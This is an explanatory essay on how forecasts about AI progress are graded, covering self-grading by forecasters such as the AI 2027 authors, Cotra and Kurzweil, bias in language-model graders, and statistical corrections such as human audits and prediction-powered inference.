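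The averages differ because seven of the 15 individual predictions concern compute, which mostly grew on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want compute to dominate, because they are less sure what a given amount of compute will achieve than how much there will be, and they can track AI's abilities directly. That is a good reason when revising a timeline but a weaker one when judging the forecasters, who deserve credit for getting compute right, though less than for seven unrelated correct predictions. They explained their choice alongside the results, so a reader can't rule out that the results influenced it, but they chose the least flattering of the three figures.

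For one measure, the grade depends on whether the prediction is taken from the authors' April 2025 model or from the graph they originally published, which contained an error and showed a faster rise. METR's measure of coding ability rose at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model path among those that matched the scenario's speed, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo were right to report both figures, because neither version is clearly the only forecast that counts. The graph was easier to read, but the authors had published the model too, and forecasters at FutureSearch had studied and adapted it.

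The scenario also follows a fictional company, so the authors had to find real counterparts. They compared the company's revenue and valuation with OpenAI's, but took the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The dates can also be unclear. A reader asked on the AI Futures Project's blog when two of the fictional models came out, because the website and a widely shared graph seemed to disagree.

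Later assessments have been somewhat more favorable. One of the scenario's authors wrote in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the February grading, and that valuation, which had been well behind, seemed to have roughly caught up. A one-year retrospective from FutureSearch called many specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. This is an impression rather than a score, but FutureSearch's forecasters had staked their reputations on slower progress than the scenario's authors expected.

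### What a pace figure hides

Grading a forecast by pace preserves information that a hit-or-miss grade loses. In the scenario, the leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and $500 billion by October. A yes-or-no question about that valuation would have resolved no with a June deadline and yes with a December one. The rise took three times as long as predicted, so the pace was about a third of the scenario's.

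But the measured pace depends on the starting point. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, which is 88% of the predicted score, but the gain of 2.5 points was only 19% of the predicted 13.

The estimate of the starting point can also change after the forecast. The authors' lowest grade was for uplift, their term for how much AI speeds up AI research. According to the same comment on Second Thoughts, its score of 17% was so low mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was growing. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI speeds up research by 10% and predicts 20% a year later. Better evidence then shows that the true figures were 3% at the start and 11% at the end. Uplift grew by eight of the predicted ten percentage points, which is 80% of the predicted pace. Measured from the original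 estimate of 10%, however, it grew by only one point, or 10% of the predicted pace. A single grade can't show that the forecaster was wrong about the starting level but nearly right about the rate of change.

Averages also hide differences between predictions. According to the author's comment, a score of 80% for money combined the revenue prediction, which was ahead of schedule, with the valuation prediction, which was behind.

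The biggest limitation of pace is that it measures every error as one of timing, on the assumption that events are following the scenario's path. *AI 2027* gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real lead among the top American companies to be two months at most. This difference isn't slow progress toward the predicted outcome, so it has no pace and doesn't affect the 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded such claims in prose and found most of them on track.

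### Which predictions to count

A reader with no connection to the authors has tracked 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. AI agents gather the evidence and draft the updates, and the reader approves every change of status. In 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable.

The first three groups contain 27 predictions. The success rate depends on what the grader divides by.

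| Predictions left out | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27 of 53 (51%) |
| Not yet testable | 27 of 44 (61%) |
| Not yet testable and emerging | 27 of 31 (87%) |

The tracker's owner reports the first figure. Leaving out the untestable predictions is fairer, because they have had no chance to succeed or fail. Leaving out the emerging ones is harder to defend, because they have some evidence but not enough for a verdict, and removing them removes most of the doubtful cases. The success rate across the 44 testable predictions will be 61% if all 13 emerging ones eventually fail and 91% if they all succeed.

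The 27 successes also include ten predictions that are only on track. These could still fail, so calling them on track is a forecast. Counting only the 14 confirmed predictions as successes gives 26% (14 of 53), but this counts every undecided prediction as a failure, so no single percentage suits a scenario that is only partly over.

The overall rate also hides a pattern that the tracker's owner considers more important. Most of the predicted advances in AI's abilities were running behind the scenario's schedule, while several predicted developments in security and government came ahead of it. For example, the scenario had an AI become very good at finding security flaws in early 2027. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws about a year before that. Averaging the two groups could make the scenario look accurate when it had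 the order of events wrong.

### What half credit does

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. By its 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its hit rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition. For example, the event might have been smaller than predicted, or a different company might have driven the predicted trend. The equivalent for a yes-or-no question is a near miss. How the grader treats partials has little effect on the overall record but a larger effect on comparisons between years.

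| Value of a partial | 2024 predictions | 2025 predictions | All 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 20% | 48% |
| Half | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| Full | 70% | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters' 2024 and 2025 predictions each had three misses, but the 2024 set had two partials and the 2025 set had five. The forecasters therefore did far worse with the 2025 set if partials count as misses, but exactly as well if partials count as hits.

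The graders are also the forecasters, and they advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. If they had started grading failed predictions as partials, the share of misses should have fallen, but it barely changed, from 34% of the first 59 predictions to 30% of the last ten. The additional partials seem to have replaced hits, which suggests stricter grading, more demanding predictions or a worse year, though ten predictions are too few to tell.

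One of the 2025 predictions graded as partly correct concerned opposition to data centers in the United States. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that the opposition became a campaign issue, but the prediction also required an effect on the 2026 election results. Half credit is reasonable here because one of the prediction's two parts came true.

Giving half credit for a partly correct prediction also reduces the penalty for being specific. If a trend has a 60% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of affecting an election if it does, predicting only the trend earns an average of 0.6 points. Adding the election lowers this to 0.3 if only full hits count, and to 0.45 with half credit for the trend alone. Forecasters still do better by leaving out the detail, but they lose less by including it. Half credit makes less sense for a prediction that came close to a threshold,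 because there is no set standard for how close it must come to earn half a point.

A hit rate doesn't measure calibration, no matter how partly correct predictions are scored. A 48% hit rate is impressive if each event had a 20% chance and poor if each had an 80% chance. The forecasters say that most of their predictions are about unlikely events, but the hit rate isn't enough to confirm this.

The *State of AI Report* marks a prediction as a miss if it comes true late. In 2018 its authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, although chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022. They also marked as a miss a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, although this happened later. Partial credit for being early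 would have raised their score, but it would also have let them claim success whenever an event finally happened.

### A math prediction beaten "in spirit"

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made ten predictions about tasks that AI would manage by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task a probability of about 80% and a harder one about 20%. She scored the predictions in August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and delegated much of the work to two language models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

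The models gave different verdicts on whether AI could organize a birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, the food and the cake. Fable's verdict was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned toward Sol but called the result unclear, because an agent might manage the party if someone went to more trouble and expense than a child's party is worth. Part of the disagreement is over how to interpret the question. A grader needs an example if an AI must actually have organized a party, but can reason from what AI does elsewhere if it is enough that an AI could organize one.

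Fable also graded more leniently on the prediction of a four-minute video with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot, which it at first counted as fulfilled. When Cotra asked the models for the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming, and she left the prediction open. Asking for an example is an easy way to check a grader that would otherwise infer that something happened because it is plausible.

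The harder math task was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra assumed the prediction had come true. Several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She conceded that this made the prediction ambiguous, but it felt "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the math itself.

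A lenient reading usually helps forecasters who grade themselves, but this one hurts Cotra's score. She gave the paper a 20% chance, so her Brier penalty is 0.64 for a yes and only 0.04 for a no. She gave the party an 80% chance, so those penalties are reversed. Suppose the year had ended in August, with the video counted as a no and a similarly doubtful prediction about a simple computer game counted as a yes.

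| Party | Math paper | Average Brier score over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.16 |
| No | No | 0.16 |
| No | Yes | 0.22 |

Two judgment calls can therefore more than double the score. The combination most favorable to the forecaster uses a lenient reading for the party and a strict one for the paper. Cotra came closer to the least favorable combination.

Her generous assessment of the paper does support another conclusion, that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. A forecaster can have a stake in the conclusions her grades support as well as in her score.

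The timing of a review can also bias the results. Cotra returned to the math prediction because it seemed to have come true, and in March she had revisited a forecast about software because progress had already made it look too cautious. A prediction that something will happen can come true before its deadline, but it can't be graded as false until the deadline passes. Reviews prompted by striking news will therefore overrepresent early successes, and only a review of all ten predictions after 31 December can correct for this.

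Cotra had an outside check on her 2025 forecasts. According to Planned Obsolescence, she had entered them in a survey run by a group called Sage, which supplied the outcomes. She was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

### How experts defend failed predictions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he lists seven defenses that they used when events went against them:

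- the conditions that the forecast assumed never came about;
- an outside shock changed the course of events;
- the predicted outcome almost happened;
- it will still happen, only later;
- politics is too unpredictable for a failure to mean much;
- the error was the right one to make, because the opposite error would have been worse;
- the outcome was unlikely, and unlikely things sometimes happen.

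Any of these explanations for a failed forecast can be true, and a conditional forecast should be void if its condition fails. But people rarely apply the same reasoning to their successes. A forecaster who wants credit for what almost happened should also give up some credit for predictions that almost failed.

Memory makes self-grading even harder. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins describes how many experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. A dated, unedited text prevents this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions in 2018 with dates running to 2050, and promised to review them every January. In the first review, Brooks (2019) left the original post unchanged, including its typos, and put new comments in a separate column.

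A fixed text can't stop a forecaster from interpreting it generously, though, as Kurzweil's record shows.

### Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' grades

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009. Kurzweil (2010) reviewed them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* and counted 147. He graded 115 (78%) as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that he often cites.

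The researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions, so he recruited volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that nine volunteers rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. A second group, recruited through a separate website, rated only 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

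The 12-point difference between the two groups gives a rough idea of how much graders with nothing to gain can disagree. The gap between Kurzweil and the more generous group is 44 points.

Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category accounts for only eight of those points. It covers predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two, which makes it a version of Tetlock's timing defense. Kurzweil justifies it by saying that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. He applies the same argument to his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. He accepts that Kapor would win if a computer first passed in 2033, but says that his own vision of the future would still have been essentially correct. This may be a fair way to describe a debate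 between two views of technology, but it is not a fair way to grade a forecast with a date.

Most of the gap comes from predictions that Kurzweil graded as entirely correct. For his prediction about computers in clothing, he counted devices carried in pockets, citing a jacket with 18 pockets. He also switched between judging predictions by their exact wording and by their purpose. When a critic said that displays projecting images directly onto the eye had not arrived, he replied that he had never said they would be common, so a few specialized products were enough. When predictions were late, he treated the exact wording as less important than the vision behind it. Each argument might be reasonable alone, but together they let the forecaster choose whichever reading helps.

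The volunteers may also have been wrong. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that ordinary readers may not know how widespread a new technology is, while Kurzweil may overestimate it. The commenter suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many change their verdicts. That would separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about wording.

The two sides also divided the book differently, into 147 predictions and 172. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil has also used a count of 108, grading 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, a total of 94%. One passage in the book says that intelligent roads are in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads are still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. The passage is half right if it counts as two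 predictions, but it fails as a single prediction because the first part was the actual prediction and the second would have been true without any new technology.

Dan Luu, a programmer who graded several futurists, started from a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% of them accurate. Armstrong's volunteers graded a different set, the predictions for 2009, so Luu's figure doesn't show that they were too generous. An accuracy percentage means little without the list of predictions it is based on.

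Longer-range predictions did worse. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 34 volunteers rated about half of them plainly false and about a quarter true or weakly true. The volunteers disagreed most about a claim that computing would be "everywhere", so that a student without a computer would rarely be an issue. Many of the predicted technologies are likely to stay once they arrive, so grading the predictions again in 2029 would probably give a higher score. The date therefore has to be part of the prediction.

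The 86% figure has also lost its qualifications over time. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil said that 86% of the predictions were correct and 78% were "exactly to the year". An article by AI for Good, a United Nations program, quotes him as saying that 86% were correct to the year. This wording counts predictions that had earned only partial credit as full successes.

Self-grading doesn't always produce flattering results. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported a lower figure than the 75% to 80% that one of their readers would have guessed. They also use their grades to adjust their next forecast, so they would mislead themselves by inflating them. But outsiders can't tell in advance which self-graders will be this strict, and self-graders have a stake in the verdict, as many of Polymarket's voters do.

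A model's grades aren't independent when the person being graded controls the model. The writer Daniel Miessler had his AI assistant find and grade every prediction he had made about AI since 2016, after someone attributed two claims to him that he was fairly sure he hadn't made. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (Magnus, 2026) discloses that Miessler built the assistant and that it runs on his machines. The disclosure helps, and a complete search of the archive is better than a selection from memory. But because Miessler controlled the grader, an independent check would require an outsider to repeat the grading with a different model and different instructions.

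### The letter and the purpose

For a short-range question, the written rules are the better default because every forecaster can read them. That argument is weaker for a prediction in prose, which often has no rules or relies on a measure that no longer exists. Grading such a prediction literally can produce a verdict that nobody cares about. *AI 2027* predicted that people would give coding agents instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. The agents became more autonomous, but few people seem to have used them that way. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct. Most readers would agree, because the scenario was about autonomy and the chat programs were an illustration.

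Grading a forecast by its purpose is difficult because the main evidence of that purpose is the forecaster's own account. Cotra says she was mostly thinking about the math, and there is no reason to doubt her, but her readers saw the words "write a paper". A forecaster who recalls a purpose after seeing the outcome may also misremember it, as Tetlock's experts misremembered their probabilities.

Grading by purpose can also make a grade harsher. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that open-source AI would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. Two years later, one grader marked this wrong because freely available models were only three to six months behind the best. The prediction had come true if it meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, but the grader chose the broader reading because the essay's case for locking down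 the laboratories depended on it. A reader objected that the prediction was a miss but not a clear one, because the gap was still large.

That grader asked what a careful reader would have understood when the essay came out. This is a better standard than the forecaster's memory because other people can apply it using the published text and its context. It allows the Slack and Teams verdict, since the surrounding passage is about agents that work like employees. It doesn't settle Cotra's math prediction as easily, because a careful reader in January could have taken "write a paper" either way. In such cases, the grader should report the score under both readings.

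Graders should still read dates and numbers literally. A careful reader would not take "by 2029" to include 2033, and a forecaster who wants more room can write "around 2029" and say how many years that covers. A grader who interprets a prediction by its purpose must find that purpose in the original text and apply it to successes as well as failures. If Kurzweil gets credit for vision when a technology is late, he should lose some when a prediction came true only because a few specialized products met its wording.

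Forecasters can make grading easier by stating why a prediction matters, so that a later grader knows what to preserve if the wording can no longer be applied as written. They can also name a successor in case a benchmark is retired. The grader of *Situational Awareness* stated in advance what would change a verdict. For example, the verdict on open-source models would return to undecided if their gap to the best models exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row. A model that writes long-range predictions could add such conditions to each one with almost no extra effort while the outcome is still unknown.

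## Checking the grader and reporting the score

An evaluator who knows how often a grader is wrong, and in which direction, can correct the reported score. The table lists six steps in order.

| Step | Reason | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the forecast and the forecaster's identity from the grader | A grader who knows them can lean towards or against the forecaster | Near misses under the same rule get different verdicts at 90% and at 10% |
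| Have the grader write down what would count before it looks for the outcome | The outcome can't influence the rule | The final verdict relies on a condition that wasn't on the list |
| Grade everything twice, with different models | Disagreements point to doubtful verdicts | People overturn many verdicts on which both models agreed |
| Plant near misses with known answers | They measure false credit directly | People can't agree on the planted answers |
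| Have people re-grade a random sample, with extra cases from confident forecasts | It shows how often real verdicts are wrong | Two people disagree with each other as often as they overturn the grader |
| Publish every verdict with its reason | Outsiders can find errors and recalculate the score | An outsider can't reproduce the score |

Some of these steps have better evidence than others. Bosse and colleagues had an expert re-grade real forecasting questions. Most tests of hiding identities, adding a second grader and planting errors come from other kinds of grading. The practice of writing down the criteria first comes from forensic science, and publishing verdicts is supported only by reasoning.

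### Hiding the forecast and the forecaster

A grader has to see the model's answer to a free-text question, which isn't necessary for a yes-or-no question. The evaluator can still hide the probability, the explanation and the model's name from the grader.

Labels alone can change a grade. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten language models rated sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. Models had picked the elements from a fixed list, so there was no writing style to recognize. The average rating was about 4.9 when the label was "your own selection" and 4.5 when it was "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, and false labels shifted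 preferences by up to 50 percentage points. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small bias from file names and suggests scrambling such details before grading.

Hiding names doesn't remove every bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the medical study, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions too high even though the names were hidden. Revealing the names on 200 questions slightly weakened the preference, by 0.094 positions, so the models were responding to something in the answers themselves. An explanation gives a grader much more to respond to than a short answer does, which is a good reason to remove it.

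None of these studies showed a grader the probability attached to a forecast. The closest evidence comes from studies of people, such as clinical trial assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. An evaluator can run a similar test on a model by having it grade the same near misses with a forecast of 10%, with a forecast of 90% and with no forecast, then comparing the verdicts.

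### Writing down what would count

Forensic laboratories use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that an examiner first studies the fingerprint from the crime scene and records its distinctive features. The examiner sees the suspect's print only after that, and any later change to the notes must be recorded. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI put more emphasis on this order partly because of circular reasoning in the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose fingerprint it had wrongly matched to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

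A forecasting grader can work in the same order. In a first run, the model gets only the question and its rules, with no web search, and lists the evidence that would lead to a yes, a no or a void. In a second run, it gets that list and searches for the outcome. For the launch to a waiting list, the model would have to decide whether invitation-only access counts before it learns that the company sent invitations. For a free-text question, the equivalent is a list of acceptable answers written before the grader reads any forecast.

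A model trained after the event may already know what happened. It is therefore safest to write the list when the question is published, and the evaluator can fix the model and prompt at the same time. The grader can still revise the list later if something unforeseen happens, but the evaluator should keep both versions. If most revisions turn noes into yeses, the outcomes are probably influencing the rules.

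This step is based on an analogy with human examiners. A language model might write a sensible list and then ignore it, so the evaluator should check some of the verdicts against the lists.

### Second graders and planted near misses

A second grader finds more doubtful cases if it differs from the first. Bosse and colleagues used two Gemini agents with identical prompts and a third agent with a different prompt. The two with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third on 100 to 102. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models. When they combined three models' ratings of how toxic or how positive a sentence was, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% to 37%.

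Two models can also make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that one grader had made with high confidence and gave the same cases to three language models. Each model repeated 80 or 81 of the errors. This may be because the written criterion clearly supported one answer, so every model chose it even where the human raters had not. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible. In a second set of 84 errors, from another grader, the human raters had been unanimous on only 17.

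Planted near misses can catch a shared error because the evaluator already knows the answer. Writing a new question about a real event is easier than inventing an event, and it lets the grader search the web as usual. For example, the evaluator can take a real launch that was limited to a waiting list and write a question whose rules require open access, so the correct verdict is no. The set also needs cases that look doubtful but should pass, since otherwise a grader could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Two people should agree on each answer before the evaluator uses it.

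Suppose the evaluator plants 40 near misses that should fail and the grader accepts 12. The false-credit rate on near misses is then 30%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 47%. The rate for all wrong forecasts will usually be lower, because most wrong forecasts are not close. If a quarter of wrong forecasts are near misses and the grader never credits the others, the overall rate is 7.5%. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tested graders on deliberately induced false claims, similarly notes that its human checks targeted selected cases, so they help explain the graders' apparent mistakes but don't show how common those mistakes are.

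Planted cases are therefore most useful for choosing a grader or a prompt before the real grading begins. Estimating how often the real verdicts are wrong requires checking a random sample of them.

### An audit of 200 forecasts

Evaluators often use a language model as a grader without checking it against human judgment. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of research on computer-generated text, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies using such a grader had explicitly validated it this way.

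Suppose a forecaster made 200 forecasts at 90%, and the grader marked 180 of them right, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. People then re-grade a random 45 of the 180 hits and all 20 misses.

| Grader's verdict | Forecasts | Re-graded | Overturned | Estimated truly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 180 | 45 | 5 | 160 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 65 | 5 | 160 |

The people overturned one in nine of the hits they checked. If the same share of all 180 hits is wrong, 20 of them should not have counted, and the corrected hit rate is 160 out of 200, or 80%.

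That share is uncertain because it comes from only 45 checks. The 95% interval for 5 out of 45 runs from about 4% to 24%, so between 7 and 43 of the 180 hits are wrong, and the corrected rate is between roughly 68% and 87%. Even the top of that range is below 90%, so the forecaster was overconfident on these questions. Bad luck with the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation, because if the forecaster were really right 90% of the time, results this far from 90% would occur in only about one in 200 such tests.

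If people had overturned only one of the 45 verdicts, the corrected rate would have been 88%, with a range from 79% to almost 90%. The forecaster could then have been either well calibrated or badly overconfident.

Evaluators need to check the forecasts marked correct as well as those marked wrong, because checking only the wrong ones will find false denials but no false credits. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model at first reviewed only the answers that a strict scoring rule had rejected. The researchers could not estimate how often a model would reject answers that the strict rule had accepted until they had a second model grade every answer.

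Confident forecasts deserve extra checks because grading errors on them change the score more. The evaluator might re-grade one in four of the confident forecasts and one in ten of the others. Each re-graded confident forecast must then count four times in the average and each of the others ten times, or the confident forecasts would get too much weight. This works only if the evaluator picks the cases at random within each group. Disputed verdicts that the evaluator sends to people to decide don't belong in the sample, because they are wrong more often than ordinary ones.

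*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends random samples with known probabilities, and warns that error rates measured on one system's output can't in general be applied to another's. Each forecaster therefore needs its own audit for free-text answers. For yes-or-no questions, one audit of the outcomes can cover every forecaster if the grader didn't see the forecasts.

Auditors make mistakes too. If the grader was right about one of the five verdicts they overturned, the corrected rate is 82% instead of 80%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that such errors affect both the human results and any correction of the grader based on them. Auditors should reach their own verdicts before they see the grader's, and a second person should repeat some of the checks.

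### Prediction-powered inference

The audit combined many verdicts from a cheap grader with a few from people. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for doing this. To estimate an average, it takes the model's average over the cases that nobody checked and subtracts the model's average error on the cases that people did check:

estimate = model's average on unchecked cases − average of (model − human) on checked cases

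For example, a model might grade 1,500 free-text answers, and people might re-grade a random 100 of them. The model marks 60% of the other 1,400 as correct. Among the 100, it wrongly marks eight answers as correct and two as incorrect, so it overstates the share of correct answers by six percentage points. The corrected estimate of that share is 60% − 6%, or 54%.

The uncertainty has two sources, the small number of checked cases and the larger number of unchecked ones:

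margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / checked cases + variance of the model's verdicts / unchecked cases)

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's verdicts only | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| 100 human verdicts only | 54% | 44% to 64% |
| Both combined | 54% | 47% to 61% |

The model's verdicts alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on a biased estimate. The combined method corrects the bias and is as precise as about 219 human verdicts alone. It is this precise because the model is right on 90% of the checked answers, so its errors vary less than the human verdicts do.

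The same method can correct a Brier score. The evaluator calculates the squared error of each checked forecast twice, once with the grader's verdict and once with the human one. In the audit of 200 forecasts, the grader's verdicts give a score of 0.090. Correcting each of the five overturned verdicts raises that forecast's squared error by 0.80, which averages 0.089 over the 45 checked hits. Hits make up 90% of the forecasts, so the correction to the overall score is 0.080 and the true score is about 0.170. Calibration error isn't a simple average over forecasts, so the evaluator should first correct the observed frequency at each probability level and then calculate calibration error from the corrected frequencies.

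Researchers already use the method to evaluate AI models. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. It combined a small number of human preferences with GPT-4o mini's judgments of about 16,000 comparisons. This had the same effect as adding 20% to 25% more human labels, a much smaller gain than in the example above. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that apply such ideas to AI evaluation.

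A poor grader can make the basic method less precise than using human labels alone, as happened in Boyeau and colleagues' protein experiment. They recommend a variant called PPI++, which gives the model's verdicts less weight the worse they predict the human labels. If the verdicts have no predictive value, their weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

The method also works when several models make the same mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated graders whose errors were strongly correlated, and others that all failed on the same 8% of cases. A related method still gave valid intervals, because their validity depended on the random human checks, not on the graders' accuracy.

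An alternative is to estimate the false-credit and false-denial rates and reverse the false-credit formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than this alternative. Fiedler compared the two methods on real questions. On mathematics, where two models differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, the raw verdicts showed a gap of about four to five points in the wrong direction. PPI++ came within about one point of the true gap.

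On the biology questions where the raw verdicts had reversed the ranking, PPI++ restored the right order but put the gap at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. One grader scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's. An evaluator with a grader that poor should claim less or find a better grader, whichever correction they use.

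### One result under three readings

An audit corrects verdicts that are wrong under the rules, but it can't settle cases where the rules allow two answers. For those cases, the evaluator can report the score under each reading.

Suppose a forecaster makes another 200 forecasts at 90%. Of these, 150 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong, and 20 are near misses that count as right only under the lenient reading.

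| Treatment of the 20 near misses | Right | Share | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: all wrong | 150 of 200 | 75% | 0.210 |
| Lenient: all right | 170 of 200 | 85% | 0.130 |
| Void: left out | 150 of 180 | 83% | 0.143 |

A conclusion holds up if every row supports it by more than chance could explain. Here the forecaster is overconfident in all three rows, and the smallest gap, five percentage points under the lenient reading, is more than two standard errors. The size of the overconfidence is unclear, so the evaluator can report it as a range of 5 to 15 percentage points.

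If the forecaster had made the same forecasts at 80%, it would look overconfident under the strict reading and underconfident under the other two. The evaluator should then say that the result depends on the 20 near misses. If one figure has to be the headline, the evaluator should choose which reading to use before seeing the numbers.

The three rows can understate the grader's influence on the score when forecasts lean both ways. If ten of the near misses had forecasts of 90% and the other ten had forecasts of 10%, applying either reading to all twenty would make ten forecasts right and ten wrong. The strict and lenient results would both be 80%, but a grader who chose a reading for each question could produce anything from 75% to 85%. The evaluator should therefore also calculate the score with every near miss decided for the forecaster, and again with every one against.

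Rankings need the same test. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* reports a reversal in its ranking of twelve models on questions about Indian financial rules. The reversal held when a model's verdicts supplemented the strict scoring rule, but not when they replaced it.

### What the checks cost

The table uses 13 minutes per question, the average for Bosse and colleagues' expert, though some questions took up to 55 minutes. The last column shows the 95% margin of error if people overturn about 10% of the verdicts they check.

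| Human checks | Hours | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | ±9 |
| 100 | 22 | ±6 |
| 400 | 87 | ±3 |
| All 1,499 | 325 | None, apart from human error |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks, so the first 100 checks reduce it more than any later 100. The audit of 200 forecasts, with its 65 checks, would take about 14 hours. Comparing a free-text answer with a known one is probably faster than researching an outcome, but each forecaster's answers need their own checks.

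An evaluator can also choose the margin of error first and then calculate how many human verdicts it requires. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops this approach in detail. In the example with 1,400 unchecked answers, a margin of five points would take about 380 human verdicts, or 83 hours, without the model's help. Prediction-powered inference would need about 200, or 44 hours.

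The other steps take less work. Hiding names and probabilities takes a few lines of code, and a second grader needs only computing time. Publishing the verdicts takes little extra work if the grader already records its reasons. The published file should include the rules in force at the time of each forecast, the verdict, a saved copy of the evidence, and a note of whether a person checked it. Publishing after the last forecast is in is safer, because forecasters then can't study the verdicts for patterns and adjust their answers.

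### Questions for someone else's calibration claim

Lee and colleagues note that evaluations graded by language models typically report a raw score without an interval. A reader with time for only one of these questions should ask about the human checks, because a lenient grader can make a calibration table look perfect.

- Who graded the forecasts, and could they see the probabilities or the forecaster's name?
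- Did the evaluator fix the rules before the outcomes were known?
- Could the forecaster have found or remembered the answers?
- How many questions did the grader void, and how many of those would have counted against the forecaster?
- Did people re-grade a random sample that included forecasts marked right, and how many verdicts did they overturn in each direction?
- How many questions are there at each probability level, and how wide are the intervals?
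- Does the conclusion hold under the strict reading, under the lenient reading, and with the doubtful cases left out?
- Can an outsider recalculate the score from the published verdicts?
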